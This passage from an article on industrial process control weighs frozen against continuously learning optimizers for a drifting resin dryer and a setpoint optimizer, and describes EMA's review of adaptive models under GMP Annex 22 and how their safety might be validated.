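How much harm an outdated estimate does depends on what the optimizer does. Suppose deposits in the resin dryer halve the effect of each degree of heat. A controller designed for a gain of 0.2 then has an actual gain of 0.1, which raises the variance by only about 5%. The optimizer could relearn the effect by making random one-degree test moves at every sample, but these would raise the variance by about 6%. Continuous learning would therefore add slightly more variance than it removed. A 33-day test would make up for its added variance in about 39 days if the new estimate remained accurate.

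Setpoint optimizers can lose much more. In the earlier profit example, if deposits moved the optimum by one degree a month and the optimizer did not follow, the plant would lose an average of €12 an hour over the first six months, or about €53,000 in total. Regular updates could prevent most of that loss, and the plant could still test each new version before using it.

Some frozen policies may keep working well over time, as ENEOS's apparently has, but the column's steam savings in later years would be better evidence of that than the lack of reported problems.

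The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors helped draft Annex 22, is reconsidering the exclusion of adaptive models and held a workshop on the subject on 30 June and 1 July 2026. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists several questions, including how manufacturers could validate adaptive models and how safeguards could remain effective as a model changes.

For a simple controller, engineers could test both ends of a range of gains in advance and let the software adapt between them. The drifting dryer's variance, for example, stays within about 6% of the minimum if its actual gain stays between 0.1 and 0.4 and the drift itself doesn't change. A neural network has no single gain to limit, so its developers would need to show that no permitted update could make it respond too strongly anywhere in its operating range. That would be much harder than proving one frozen version safe.
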